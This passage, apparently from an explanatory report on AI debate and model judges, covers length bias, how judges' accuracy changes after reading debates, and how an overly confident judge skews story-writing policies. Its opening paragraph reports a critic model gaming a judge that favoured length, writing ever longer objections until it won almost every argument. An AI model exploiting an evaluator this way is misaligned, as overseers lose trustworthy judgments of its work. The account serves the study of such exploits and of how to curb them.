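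The critic could exploit the judge too. The judge favoured long text, so in early experiments the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every argument. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by capping the critic at 150 words, which also limits how well it can explain a subtle mistake. They had to find a workable cap by trial and error.

Reading arguments can make a language model a better or worse judge. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to language models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy changed little for most of the other models. A developer would have to test each judge on questions with known answers before relying on it.

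Such a test is hard to design for fiction and other open-ended writing, where there are no known answers and the judge's taste may be the problem. In the short-story study, people preferred the reasoning model's stories 55.2% of the time, which implies a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.2. The automated judge preferred them 98.3% of the time, which implies a gap of 4.1. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy for the people's scores would multiply the odds of writing the favoured kind of story by 1.2. The best policy for the judge's scores would multiply those odds by 58, so readers who were almost evenly divided would get nearly all their stories in one style.
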